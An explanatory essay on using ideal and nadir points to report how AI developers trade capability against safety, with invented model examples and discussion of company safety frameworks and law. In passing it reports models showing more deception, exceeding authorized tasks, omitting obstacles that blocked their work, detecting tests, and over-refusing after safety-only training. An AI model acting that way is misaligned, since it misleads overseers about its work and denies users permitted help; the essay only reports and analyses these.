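# Ideal and nadir points as a way for AI developers to report trade-offs between capability and safety

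## Pareto fronts, ideal points and nadir points

The ideal point and the nadir point are basic tools of multiobjective optimization, the study of choices among options that differ on several conflicting goals. The ideal point lists the best score attainable on each goal separately. The nadir point lists the worst score on each goal among the options that can't be improved on one goal without doing worse on another. Together they show how much can be gained or lost on each goal, and computing them doesn't require deciding which goal matters more.

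An AI developer may face such a choice when it has several candidate models, one better at programming and another more reliable at refusing dangerous requests, and can release only one. An outsider who sees only the released model learns little about what the developer gave up to get it. The most direct account would be the rate at which the developer would trade one goal for the other, but developers' safety policies do not include this rate. The developer could in principle publish the ideal and nadir points of its candidates instead. Whether these points would honestly summarize how much safety the developer gave up for capability depends first on what they measure.

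### Definitions

An objective is a quantity that a decision-maker wants to make as good as possible, such as a model's score on a capability or safety test. With *m* objectives, each option *x* has the scores $f_1(x), \dots, f_m(x)$. The feasible set $X$ contains every option open to the decision-maker. *A primer on interactive multiobjective optimization*, which introduces the DESDEO software framework for such problems, defines an option as feasible if it meets all the problem's constraints. An AI developer is constrained by its methods, compute and time, so its feasible set contains every model and configuration it could have produced with them, including those it never built.

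One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. In symbols, $x$ dominates $y$ when

$$f_i(x) \ge f_i(y) \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{and} \quad f_j(x) > f_j(y) \text{ for at least one } j.$$

An option is Pareto-optimal if no other feasible option dominates it. Any feasible option that scores better than a Pareto-optimal option on one objective must score worse on at least one other. The Pareto front is the set of score vectors of the Pareto-optimal options.

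Miettinen (2008), in *Introduction to Multiobjective Optimization*, argues that if the problem is correctly specified, a rational decision-maker's final choice is always Pareto-optimal, so the rest of the feasible set can be ignored. If an AI company releases a model that another of its candidates dominates on capability and safety, the most likely explanation is that the specification omits an objective, such as the cost of running the model.

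With $P^*$ for the set of Pareto-optimal options, the two points are

$$z_i^{\text{ideal}} = \max_{x \in X} f_i(x), \qquad z_i^{\text{nadir}} = \min_{x \in P^*} f_i(x), \qquad i = 1, \dots, m.$$

The maximum runs over the whole feasible set, while the minimum runs over the Pareto-optimal options alone.

Higher scores are better in these formulas, because people usually read capability and safety scores that way. Most optimization papers instead minimize every objective. *Efficient search strategies for constrained multiobjective blackbox optimization* (Le Digabel, Lesage-Landry and colleagues, 2025) defines the ideal point as a list of minima and the nadir point as a list of maxima over the Pareto-optimal options, so the ideal point lies below the front in its diagrams. Li (2024) uses the same convention in *A Survey of Decomposition-Based Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization* and notes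 that the definitions carry over to maximization. Multiplying an objective by −1 converts it between the two.

### An example with three models

Suppose a developer can produce exactly three models and tests each for capability, the percentage of programming problems it solves, and safety, the percentage of harmful requests it refuses. In this fictitious example, the (capability, safety) scores are (90, 40) for model P, (70, 80) for model Q and (50, 95) for model R.

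None of the three models dominates another, because each gain in safety comes with a loss of capability. All three are therefore Pareto-optimal and together make up the front. The trade-off changes along the front. Moving from P to Q gives up 20 points of capability for 40 points of safety, while moving from Q to R gives up another 20 for only 15. Another model scoring (90, 35) would match P on capability but be less safe, so P would dominate it.

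The best capability score is P's 90 and the best safety score is R's 95, so the ideal point is (90, 95). No model has both scores, and a developer with one that did would not have to trade capability against safety. The worst capability score on the front is R's 50 and the worst safety score is P's 40, so the nadir point is (50, 40). No model has both of these scores either, and each of the three models would dominate one that did.

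The two points give each score a position within its range, namely

$$\frac{f_i(x) - z_i^{\text{nadir}}}{z_i^{\text{ideal}} - z_i^{\text{nadir}}}.$$

This fraction is 0 at the nadir and 1 at the ideal. For Q it is (70 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 50%, on capability and (80 − 40)/(95 − 40), or about 73%, on safety.

| Model | Capability | Safety | Way from nadir to ideal, capability | Way from nadir to ideal, safety |
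|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 40 | 100% | 0% |
| Q | 70 | 80 | 50% | 73% |
| R | 50 | 95 | 0% | 100% |

If the developer released Q and published the ideal and nadir points beside its scores, a reader could tell that the company had given up half of the available range in capability and a little over a quarter of the range in safety. The reader couldn't work out either fraction from Q's scores alone.

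The front depends on which models are available, and a real developer tests only a handful from an enormous feasible set. Miettinen likewise notes that in evolutionary algorithms, which improve a population of candidate solutions over many rounds, a solution that nothing else in the population dominates may still not be Pareto optimal, for instance because the search stopped too early. Suppose another month of work would have given the developer a model T with scores of (92, 60), which dominates P. The ideal point would move to (92, 95), and the nadir point would move to (50, 60), because T would now have the lowest safety score on the front. If the developer had published the old nadir, its safety score of 40 would have overstated how much safety had to be sacrificed for capability.

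### The nadir point and the worst score overall

The nadir point can be far from the list of the worst scores that any feasible model gets on each objective, though that list would be simpler to report. *A Hybrid Integrated Multi-Objective Optimization Procedure for Estimating Nadir Point* (Deb, Miettinen and Sharma, 2009) calls the list the worst objective vector and shows the difference in a diagram of a problem with two objectives. The list may include scores from models off the Pareto front, which no one would have good reason to choose.

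If a failed training run, S, with scores of (20, 10) is added to P, Q and R, the front and the nadir point do not change, because all three other models dominate S. The worst objective vector, however, becomes (20, 10). On a scale that starts there, P's safety score of 40 is (40 − 10)/(95 − 10), or about 35%, of the way up, although P is the least safe model that anyone would have reason to release. Q's position on safety rises from 73% to 82%. A developer that used the worst objective vector as its baseline could therefore make every release look better by counting more of its failures as feasible options. Counting them would not change the nadir point, which depends only on Pareto-optimal models.

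That protection makes the nadir point harder to find than the ideal point. Finding the ideal point takes one search per objective, and each search can leave out the other objectives. Deb and colleagues explain that finding the nadir point requires first establishing that the options with the worst scores are Pareto-optimal, which becomes hard with three or more objectives.

### What the two points were devised for

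Researchers introduced the ideal and nadir points to help people choose between options, not as a form of public disclosure. Deb and Miettinen's *A Review of Nadir Point Estimation Procedures Using Evolutionary Approaches* gives several reasons for wanting to know the nadir point, all of which concern making that choice. One is to show the decision-maker the range of each objective, so that expectations stay realistic. A manager who hopes for a model with 90 on capability and 90 on safety can see from P, Q and R's ideal point that each score is attainable separately. The nadir point shows how low either score can fall when the other objective has priority. Some methods also use the nadir point in their calculations. The guess method, for example, looks for the option whose smallest weighted improvement over the nadir point is as large as possible.

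The other main use is to put objectives on a common scale. If the developer had recorded capability as a fraction, from 0.50 to 0.90, and safety as a percentage, from 40 to 95, differences in safety would far outweigh differences in capability in any sum or measure of distance. *A Survey of Normalization Methods in Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms*, by He, Ishibuchi and colleagues, reports that most evolutionary algorithms for several objectives may fail to find good, evenly spread solutions when differences in scale are left uncorrected. The ideal and nadir points give the range of the front, and dividing by that range corrects for the difference. *Effects of Objective Normalization on Regions of Interest* (2026) gives the standard formula for minimization, which maps the ideal point to 0 and the nadir point to 1. It adds that the true points are unknown in real applications, so algorithms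 use approximations of both.

Rescaling removes the units but does not make the two objectives equally important. In the P, Q and R example, capability has a range of 40 points and safety a range of 55, so anyone who treats one per cent of each range as equal on the common scale is in effect trading 40 points of capability for 55 of safety. That ratio depends on the spread of the candidates, not on anyone's judgement about harm. If T replaces P, the ranges become 42 and 35 points, and the implied ratio changes even though everyone's opinion stays the same.

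### When preferences enter

The Pareto front narrows the choice, but P, Q and R are all equally good in the mathematical sense, so choosing between them requires another criterion. Miettinen, following a classification that Hwang and Masud published in 1979, sorts the methods for choosing into four families, according to whether the decision-maker's preferences are used before, during or after the search for solutions, or not at all.

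In a priori methods, the decision-maker first states preferences, often as weights on the objectives, and an algorithm then looks for the option that fits them best. People must therefore commit before they know what is possible, and their expectations may be far too high or too low. Weights can also mislead. Miettinen cites an example of choosing a spouse from three candidates on five criteria, in which giving by far the largest weight to the most important criterion selects the candidate who is worst on that criterion. Similarly, an AI developer that announced a 70% weight on safety would not be guaranteed a safe model.

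In a posteriori methods, the analyst first generates a representative set of Pareto-optimal options, and the decision-maker then picks one. This gives an overview of the options, but producing the set can take a lot of resources, and the set becomes difficult to take in with more than two objectives. The decision-maker also still needs preferences to choose. Suppose a developer values safety at a constant rate relative to capability and picks Q from P, Q and R. Preferring Q to P means that 40 points of safety are worth at least 20 points of capability to the developer, and preferring Q to R means that 15 points of safety are worth at most 20 points of capability. The choice therefore implies that the developer values each point of safety at between 0.5 and about 1.3 points of capability, even if it never states a rate.

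Interactive methods alternate between the two activities. The decision-maker sees a few solutions, says what should improve, then sees new ones, and may change their mind along the way. DESDEO recommends these methods mainly because they show people which trade-offs exist and whether what they want is feasible. *Demonstrating the Applicability of PAINT to Computationally Expensive Real-life Multiobjective Optimization* (2011), which describes one such application, assumes that a decision-maker's stated preferences are partial and perhaps flawed.

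The remaining methods are no-preference methods, in which the analyst does not ask the decision-maker about preferences. Instead, the analyst assumes what a reasonable compromise looks like, typically something in the middle of the Pareto-optimal set, and computes the option that matches it. According to the same 2011 paper, these methods apply when the decision-maker is unavailable or does not want to be involved. *Standardization of Multi-Objective QUBOs* (2025), a paper on problems with yes-or-no variables, extends this to cases where someone deliberately leaves out preference information. A developer that cannot say how much capability a gain in safety is worth is in much the same position as an absent decision-maker. A no-preference method needs only the candidates' scores and, to put them on a common scale, the ideal and nadir points.

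Miettinen (1998), in *No-Preference Methods*, considers it quite unlikely that a no-preference method will find the solution the decision-maker would like best, and recommends these methods for people who have no special expectations and will be content with any optimal solution. A company about to release a product seldom fits that description. The methods are also less neutral than their name suggests. Miettinen concedes in the later chapter that accepting a particular rule can itself count as a preference, and she offers "methods of neutral preferences" as an alternative name. A developer that let a rule select Q would therefore have to defend the rule, though not a rate of exchange.

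## What safety frameworks report now, and why they give no rate of exchange

Most leading AI developers publish safety frameworks, which are company policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from AI. These include rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. Anthropic issued the first framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI. A framework would be the natural place for a developer to state how much capability it would give up for a given gain in safety, but those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind give no such rate. Anthropic's comes closest, because the company has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks.

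### Anthropic's risk-benefit determination

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in December. Under this policy, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models in earlier reports. For each threat, such as help with biological weapons or sabotage by a model with harmful goals of its own, Anthropic describes its evidence, its safeguards and the risk that remains despite them. It then assesses the overall risk and makes a "risk-benefit determination", explaining whether and why it believes the benefits justify the risks. The policy contains no unit for measuring benefits, and Anthropic does not have to say how much more risk would have changed its answer.

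Anthropic has extra duties when it relies on marginal risk, the argument that its own models add relatively little to the risk other developers' models already pose. If it judges industry-wide risk to be high and uses this argument to justify going ahead, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also set out the benefits of keeping its models or advancing the frontier, and describe what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, normally approve a Risk Report. When marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it too.

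These duties make it harder for a developer to excuse its own risks by pointing to competitors, and Anthropic also promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even where its marginal contribution is small. But a comparison with competitors does not show how much safety a developer gave up by choosing one of its own models over another. Suppose the developer in the earlier example has a rival whose model refuses only 30% of harmful requests. The developer's models P, Q and R refuse 40%, 80% and 95%, so it can call any of them an improvement on the rival's model.

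One commitment in the policy does mention cost. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard, and Anthropic could adopt it at comparable or lower effort or cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it will not necessarily delay a release to do so. The commitment compares Anthropic's cost with the competitor's, rather than with what Anthropic thinks the extra safety is worth.

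Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February 2026, has about four pages on the benefits of the company operating at the frontier, with headings on especially beneficial uses of AI and on informing the world about AI. The determination and the overall risk assessment share a section that is less than a page long.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is much more detailed about risk. It makes eight numbered claims about misalignment, a model's tendency to act in unethical or unintended ways. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), these claims alone would put the risk at "very low", but Anthropic settled on "low" because it was less certain than before. Anthropic weighed the risk against the benefits of its delayed and restricted release of the model Mythos Preview, its refusal to support certain surveillance and autonomous weapons, its backing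 for some safety laws, its publication of safety information and its alignment research. It concluded that its continued AI development passes a cost-benefit test. Mowshowitz sees some merit in several of these benefits, but objects that Anthropic cannot be objective about the result.

There is also a problem that an impartial judge would not solve. Most of these are benefits of Anthropic's being a leading AI company, so the determination compares carrying on with stopping. A yes to that question says very little about the trade-off between one model and another. Suppose the developer applies a cost-benefit test to Q alone. Let each point of capability bring a benefit $v$, let each point by which safety falls short of 100 cause a harm $h$, and count releasing nothing as zero. Q passes if

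$$70v > 20h, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{h}{v} < 3.5.$$

So the developer values a point of safety at less than 3.5 points of capability. A developer with a rate below 0.5 would prefer P, one with a rate between 0.5 and about 1.3 would prefer Q, and one with a higher rate would prefer R. All three developers could truthfully report that Q passed.

### Safety as a constraint

Most frameworks set a level of risk that a model must not exceed and leave the developer free to pursue capability below it, rather than weighing benefits against risks in this way. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, introduced on May 28 (OpenAI, 2026), sorts capabilities into three tiers of risk in each of three areas: cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, and if this exceeds the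 acceptable level, it does not deploy the model unless further safeguards reduce the risk enough.

That document explains how OpenAI meets its legal obligations. The company's own rules are in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks capabilities that could create new risks of severe harm. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" those risks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) has a similar structure. It defines critical capability levels, and a model that reaches one needs an adequate case for its safety before external release.

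In the notation of the previous section, with capability as $f_1$ and the safety objectives as $f_2, \dots, f_m$, such a policy amounts to

$$\max_{x \in X} f_1(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_i(x) \ge \tau_i, \qquad i = 2, \dots, m,$$

where $\tau_i$ is the threshold for safety objective $i$. The formula is an idealization, since real frameworks rely heavily on expert judgement and the thresholds are seldom test scores. If the problem has a single solution, that solution is Pareto-optimal. Any model that dominated it would meet the same thresholds and be at least as capable, so it would be a solution too.

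A threshold therefore picks out a point on the Pareto front, but it does not reveal a rate of exchange. With a safety threshold of 75, the developer rejects P and releases Q, the more capable of the two remaining models. Any threshold above 40 and up to 80 would give the same result. Choosing Q over P gives up 20 points of capability in the example, but the rule would still have selected Q if it had scored anywhere from 51 to 89 on capability, a loss of between 1 and 39 points.

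Inferring a range of rates from a choice of Q, as in the previous section, assumes a constant rate, which a threshold rule doesn't have. No gain in capability can make up for a safety score below the threshold, and additional safety above it counts for nothing. A model scoring (71, 76) would therefore beat Q, at (70, 80), despite giving up four points of safety for one of capability. Few people would say that either part of this rule describes what they care about. The developer may have chosen 75 because it had looked at all three models and liked Q best. The threshold would then reflect a rate of exchange, but readers couldn't tell that from the published number.

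Anthropic's policy used to be closer to the formula. Williams and Freund quote an earlier description in which the company publicly promised to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that language in February 2026. Anthropic's main argument was that a company which paused alone would fall behind less careful developers. It also argued that the old rules discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund at first rather disliked the change, but came to prefer openness about such limits to a commitment the company would not keep.

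Thresholds can also change. Version 3.3 of the policy, from May 2026, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic says was meant to track the threat of concern better. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may give relevant threat actors significant help, but judges that the models do not meet the new threshold. Thresholds can also depend on what other companies do. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists six developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose frameworks indicate that they consider risk relative to competitors' models. A developer might, for example,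 lower its safeguards after a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. When $\tau_i$ depends on what competitors do, even a precise threshold is poor evidence of how much the developer values safety.

In August 2026, OpenAI also said that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework and requiring new monitoring that adds roughly 20% to computing costs, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Two weeks later, on September 1, it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which called for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation to continue a frontier reinforcement learning run, not only to release the finished model. These changes would add constraints earlier,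 but the proposed guidelines still concern whether work may go ahead and give no figure for how much capability a reduction in risk is worth.

### What European and Californian law requires

The two main sets of legal rules follow the same pattern. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Under the Code, a developer gives the EU's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report, which describes the model, its safeguards and the assessment of its systemic risks, meaning severe risks on a large scale. The developer must also justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable. OpenAI includes in its justification the foreseeable conditions under which the conclusion might no longer hold, and it considers at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. Most of the content goes to the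 regulator, and the public may see only a summary.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires more public disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework and, with each new frontier model, a transparency report that summarizes their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Williams and Freund find the information in Anthropic's Risk Reports broadly consistent with what companies must provide under the Californian and European rules.

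Neither set of rules requires a developer to report the models it could have released instead, or to state a rate of exchange. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes contributing to more than 50 deaths or to $1 billion of damage in a single incident. These two figures only mark where harm becomes severe enough to fall under the rules. Dividing the second by the first gives $20 million per death, which can look like a rate of exchange, but OpenAI does not promise to spend that much to prevent a death, or offer to accept a death in return for that much revenue.

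### Two releases of Astra

Two decisions OpenAI made in the autumn of 2026 show how little an outsider can infer from a release. The company decided not to go ahead with the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorized tasks.

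The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's standards can stop a release. If the scores were public, it would also give outsiders some information about OpenAI's rate of exchange. For example, if GPT-6.1 Astra were 5 points more capable and 10 points less safe than the model already on sale, a developer that rejected it and had a constant rate would have to value a point of safety at more than half a point of capability. Because neither difference is public, an outsider cannot calculate even this lower limit.

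The safety results for GPT-6.2 Astra are harder to interpret because they are mixed. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. It took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. If each test counts as a separate objective, neither model dominates the other on safety, and anyone who calls one safer has to weigh improper actions against unreported problems.

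The announcement doesn't show whether OpenAI made that judgement or found that the new model met every standard. OpenAI also added instructions to its coding agent, Codex, that substantially reduce the omissions. The same model therefore gives two different points in the feasible set, one with those instructions and one without, and a front drawn from the scores without them would misplace the product that Codex customers use. The scores also call for some caution, because passages of the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026) describe more signs that the model detected when it was being tested.

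In *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November, OpenAI acknowledges that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. It has not said how long a delay it would accept for a given improvement in safety.

### Why a developer may have no rate to state

A developer may lack a rate of exchange because it has no common measure for capability and safety. Decision theorists call preferences incomplete when a person neither prefers one of two options nor regards them as equally good. Suppose the developer is sure that a point of safety is worth between 0.4 and 0.6 points of capability, but has no more precise rate. It can then rule out R, because Q is better than R at every rate in that range, but it cannot rank P and Q, because P is better at 0.4 and Q at 0.6.

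Incomplete preferences differ from indifference. A developer that found P and Q exactly equal would choose P as soon as it gained one point of capability. With the incomplete preferences described here, P at (91, 40) is still better than Q at one end of the range and worse at the other, so the developer still can't rank them. The benefits in Anthropic's August report suggest that setting a rate is hard. A careful person might reasonably decline to say how many points on a biological weapons test a year of support for safety legislation is worth. But a developer with no single rate may still be able to say honestly that it lies "between 0.4 and 0.6". That would tell the public a great deal, so lacking a single rate doesn't excuse a developer from giving a range.

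People within a company also disagree. Anthropic concedes in its policy that safety work can require sacrifices from several parts of the company and be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, while a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and the board of OpenAI Ireland oversee material changes to the governance framework. A group whose members disagree can still have a collective rate in some cases. If there are only two objectives and each committee member has a constant rate, majority votes between pairs of models always match the preferences of the member whose rate is in the middle, so the committee could publish that person's rate. With three objectives this can fail, as in another invented example.

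| Model | Capability | Refusing harmful requests | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| B | 70 | 90 | 80 |
| C | 80 | 70 | 90 |

Suppose three executives choose between A, B and C by majority vote, two options at a time, and each votes according to a different column of the table. B beats A on refusals and honesty, C beats B on capability and honesty, and A beats C on capability and refusals. Each option loses to another, so the winner depends on the order of the votes. A rate of exchange inferred from the result would reflect that order more than the company's values. All three executives could still agree on the scores, and therefore on an ideal point of (90, 90, 90) and a nadir point of (70, 70, 70).

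Even a single person with firm values may not know what the test scores mean for the world. A rate of exchange between scores combines a value judgement, such as how bad a pandemic would be compared with slower medical research, with an estimate of how much each point on a test changes the chance of a pandemic. These estimates can be extremely uncertain. As thezvi recounts, the August report cites figures for the risk of a catastrophe from novel biological weapons that range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. The upper figure is 400 times the lower one, and thezvi considers even the upper one too low. OpenAI describes its work on harmful manipulation, and most of its tiers for loss of control, as exploratory. When the harm is this uncertain, a precise rate between scores would give a false impression of knowledge. The developer could still publish its value judgement separately, for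 instance as the yearly chance of a given catastrophe that it would accept for a given benefit.

The remaining reason is that a developer may have a rate and prefer to keep it private. A statement that the company will accept a certain number of expected deaths for a certain gain would hurt it in the press and hurt it more in court. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, found that mock jurors tended to punish companies for having weighed the cost of a safety measure against the lives it would save, even though regulators do this routinely. Competitors could also learn something from a published rate about how the company plans its products. Anthropic already reserves the right to redact its Risk Reports to meet legal obligations and to protect trade secrets, public safety and privacy. It has promised to disclose that each redaction exists, but it could leave out a rate without redacting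 anything, because its policy doesn't require one.

### Being unable and being unwilling

A developer may be unable to give a rate because its preferences are incomplete, its staff disagree or it is uncertain about harm, or it may be unwilling because it fears lawsuits and competitors. Outsiders can't tell which from the framework, which has thresholds and no rate in either case, and an unwilling developer has a motive to say it is unable. Asking for the rate again would not help, but asking for the ideal and nadir points might, because a developer can compute these from its candidates' scores without deciding what safety is worth.

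No leading developer appears to publish either point for its models. This does not prove that they are hiding a rate of exchange, because the two points depend on unreleased models, whose scores may be trade secrets or may not exist because nobody ran the tests. Outsiders can't easily supply the points themselves, since even a reviewer with privileged access may rely only on the developer's own report, as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) did. But if a developer's only stated reason for not giving a rate is that its preferences are incomplete, it has no reason to withhold the two points.

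The nadir point would also make existing thresholds easier to judge, because a reader who sees only a threshold cannot tell whether meeting it requires giving up any capability. In the example with P, Q and R, the safety scores on the front run from 40 to 95. A threshold of 75 lies about 64% of the way up that range and rules out the most capable model. A threshold of 35 would also sound like a safety commitment, but it lies below the nadir, so every model on the front already meets it and the developer gives up no capability by adopting it.

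## With two objectives, both points can be computed exactly

A developer that scores its models only on capability and safety can compute both points from two models on the front, the most capable and the safest. The ideal point consists of the most capable model's capability score and the safest model's safety score. The nadir point consists of their other two scores.

### Why two models are enough

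In the running example, P is the most capable model and R is the safest. Optimization researchers put the scores of such options in a payoff table, which has one row for each objective. Each row lists all the scores of the option that is best on that objective.

| Row | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable model (P) | 90 | 40 |
| Safest model (R) | 50 | 95 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right gives the ideal point, (90, 95). The lower number in each column gives the nadir point, (50, 40). Both match the values found earlier by inspecting all three models, although Q does not appear in the table.

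Suppose some Pareto-optimal model $y$ were less safe than P. No model is more capable than P, so P would be at least as capable as $y$ and also safer. P would then dominate $y$, so $y$ could not be Pareto-optimal. No model on the front is therefore less safe than P, and since P is itself on the front, its safety score is the safety part of the nadir. The same argument with the objectives swapped shows that R's capability score is the capability part.

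In *Nadir Values*, Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl (2000) prove this result and add that the front must lie inside the rectangle whose four corners are the ideal point, the nadir point and the two extreme models. In *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator*, Auger, Brockhoff and colleagues (2026) give a similar proof for any problem with two objectives, if both extreme solutions exist and are Pareto-optimal. They use it to find the nadir point of artificial test problems without first approximating the front. The argument does not extend to three objectives, because a model less safe than P could then avoid being dominated by doing better on the third.

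With two objectives, a company that publishes its ideal and nadir points also reveals the exact scores of its two extreme models, even if it never released those models. For example, if the ideal point is (90, 95) and the nadir point is (50, 40), the two extreme models score (90, 40) and (50, 95).

### Ties

The proof relies on P being Pareto-optimal, and a search for the highest capability score does not guarantee that. Suppose the developer also has P′, with scores of (90, 25), perhaps a version of P from before its last round of safety training. P dominates P′, but their capability scores are equal, so a program that maximizes only capability may return P′. The payoff table would then contain 25 instead of 40, and the developer would report a nadir point of (50, 25). The range of safety scores would grow from 55 points to 70, and Q's position within it would rise from 73% to 79%.

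With two objectives, an unbroken tie can only lower the reported nadir, because the search can't return a model safer than the safest of those tied, which is on the front. A developer that doesn't check for ties therefore risks making its releases look better than they are, but not worse.

Breaking ties by the second objective solves this. Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl do this in two steps, which here are finding the highest capability score and then finding the safest model that reaches it. This gives P. Repeating the steps with the objectives swapped gives the other extreme, R, for a total of four searches. Researchers call each result a lexicographic optimum because dictionaries order words the same way, with the second letter mattering only when the first letters are equal. *Hypervolume-based column-and-constraint generation for bi-objective two-stage robust mixed-integer programs* (2026)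 uses the same definition and notes that the order of the objectives matters.

A quicker method is to search once for the highest value of capability plus a small weight $w$ times safety. Any positive weight rules out P′, but too large a weight rules out P as well. P scores $90 + 40w$ and Q scores $70 + 80w$, so P scores higher only if $w$ is below 0.5. At a weight of 0.6, the search would return Q, and the developer would report 80 as the lowest safety score on the front. The two-step method doesn't need a weight.

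Ties occur in published results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a test in which four models worked as coding agents. The test used 61 malicious requests and 61 benign or dual-use requests, and each model received every request ten times.

| Model | Benign and dual-use requests completed | Malicious requests refused | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
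| Opus 5 | 99.7% | 83.6% | none |
| Mythos 5 | 99.0% | 90.7% | none |
| Mythos 5.1 | 98.4% | 90.3% | Mythos 5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 90.7% | Mythos 5 |

Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 share the highest refusal rate, 90.7%. With 610 runs per model, that rate means 553 refusals each, so the tie is exact. If these four models were the whole feasible set, the tie-break would select Mythos 5, and the front would consist of Mythos 5 and Opus 5. The nadir for completed requests would be 99.0%, 0.7 points below the ideal. If a search returned Sonnet 5 instead, the nadir would be 96.9% and the range 2.8 points, four times as wide. Differences this small may be due to chance, and Anthropic notes that its ranking ignores the margin of error.

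Ties are most likely when several models reach the top of a scale. On a set of election-related prompts in the same document, four of five models tested without a system prompt gave harmless responses to every prompt that broke the rules. Three of those four also refused none of the benign prompts, so all three are best on both objectives. The ideal and nadir points then coincide, and the formula for a model's position between them divides zero by zero. Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl exclude such cases because the objectives do not conflict. For an AI developer, such a result could also mean that the test is too easy to reveal a conflict.

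### Models that refuse everything, and models that refuse nothing

Because the two extreme models fix both points, the points depend on which models count as available. By many measures, the safest model is one that refuses every request. Any developer could easily make one, so it belongs to the feasible set as defined earlier. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that work with images as well as text, includes a "non-harmful rate" that counts every refusal as safe, so a model that always refused would score 100%. By contrast, *Pragma-VL* (2026) rates harmlessness from −2 to 2 and gives a bare refusal of a sensitive request 0, reserving the two highest scores for refusals that include an explanation. On that scale, a model that refused everything without explanation would not be the safest extreme.

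Training for safety alone can also make a model refuse too often. *SafeSearch* (2025) trained AI search agents with rewards for both safety and helpfulness, then tested them on 300 prompts designed to detect excessive refusal. A version trained without the helpfulness reward refused more than twice as often as the version trained with both rewards.

The other extreme is a model with no safety training. Anthropic keeps "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have no safeguards, and used one for several tests of biological and chemical capabilities because refusals were lowering the scores. The most capable version on such a test may therefore be one the company would never offer to the public. This isn't guaranteed, since the helpful-only version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks.

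Suppose the developer in the example adds a model Z that refuses everything, with scores of (0, 100), and a helpful-only model H, with scores of (92, 5). No other model dominates either of them, so each changes both the ideal point and the nadir point.

| Feasible set | Ideal point | Nadir point | Q's position, capability | Q's position, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R | (90, 95) | (50, 40) | 50% | 73% |
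| P, Q, R, Z | (90, 100) | (0, 40) | 78% | 67% |
| P, Q, R, H | (92, 95) | (50, 5) | 48% | 83% |
| P, Q, R, Z, H | (92, 100) | (0, 5) | 76% | 79% |

With both extremes included, Q appears to be more than three quarters of the way up on each objective, although its scores have not changed. Z and H are Pareto-optimal, unlike the failed training run S in the earlier example, so a developer that wants to exclude them needs a separate rule.

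One option is to set minimum scores before looking for the Pareto front. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (Yin, Li and Wang, 2026) describes a method that does this on a smaller scale. An AI agent proposes corrections to its own failed attempts at tasks and is then trained on the best of them. Before computing a Pareto front of these corrections, the method discards any that fall below set levels for usefulness, valid tool use or avoiding needless refusals. This removes corrections that only refuse a legitimate task. A developer comparing whole models could similarly require a capability score of at least 45, which would exclude Z, and a safety score of at least 30, which would exclude H.

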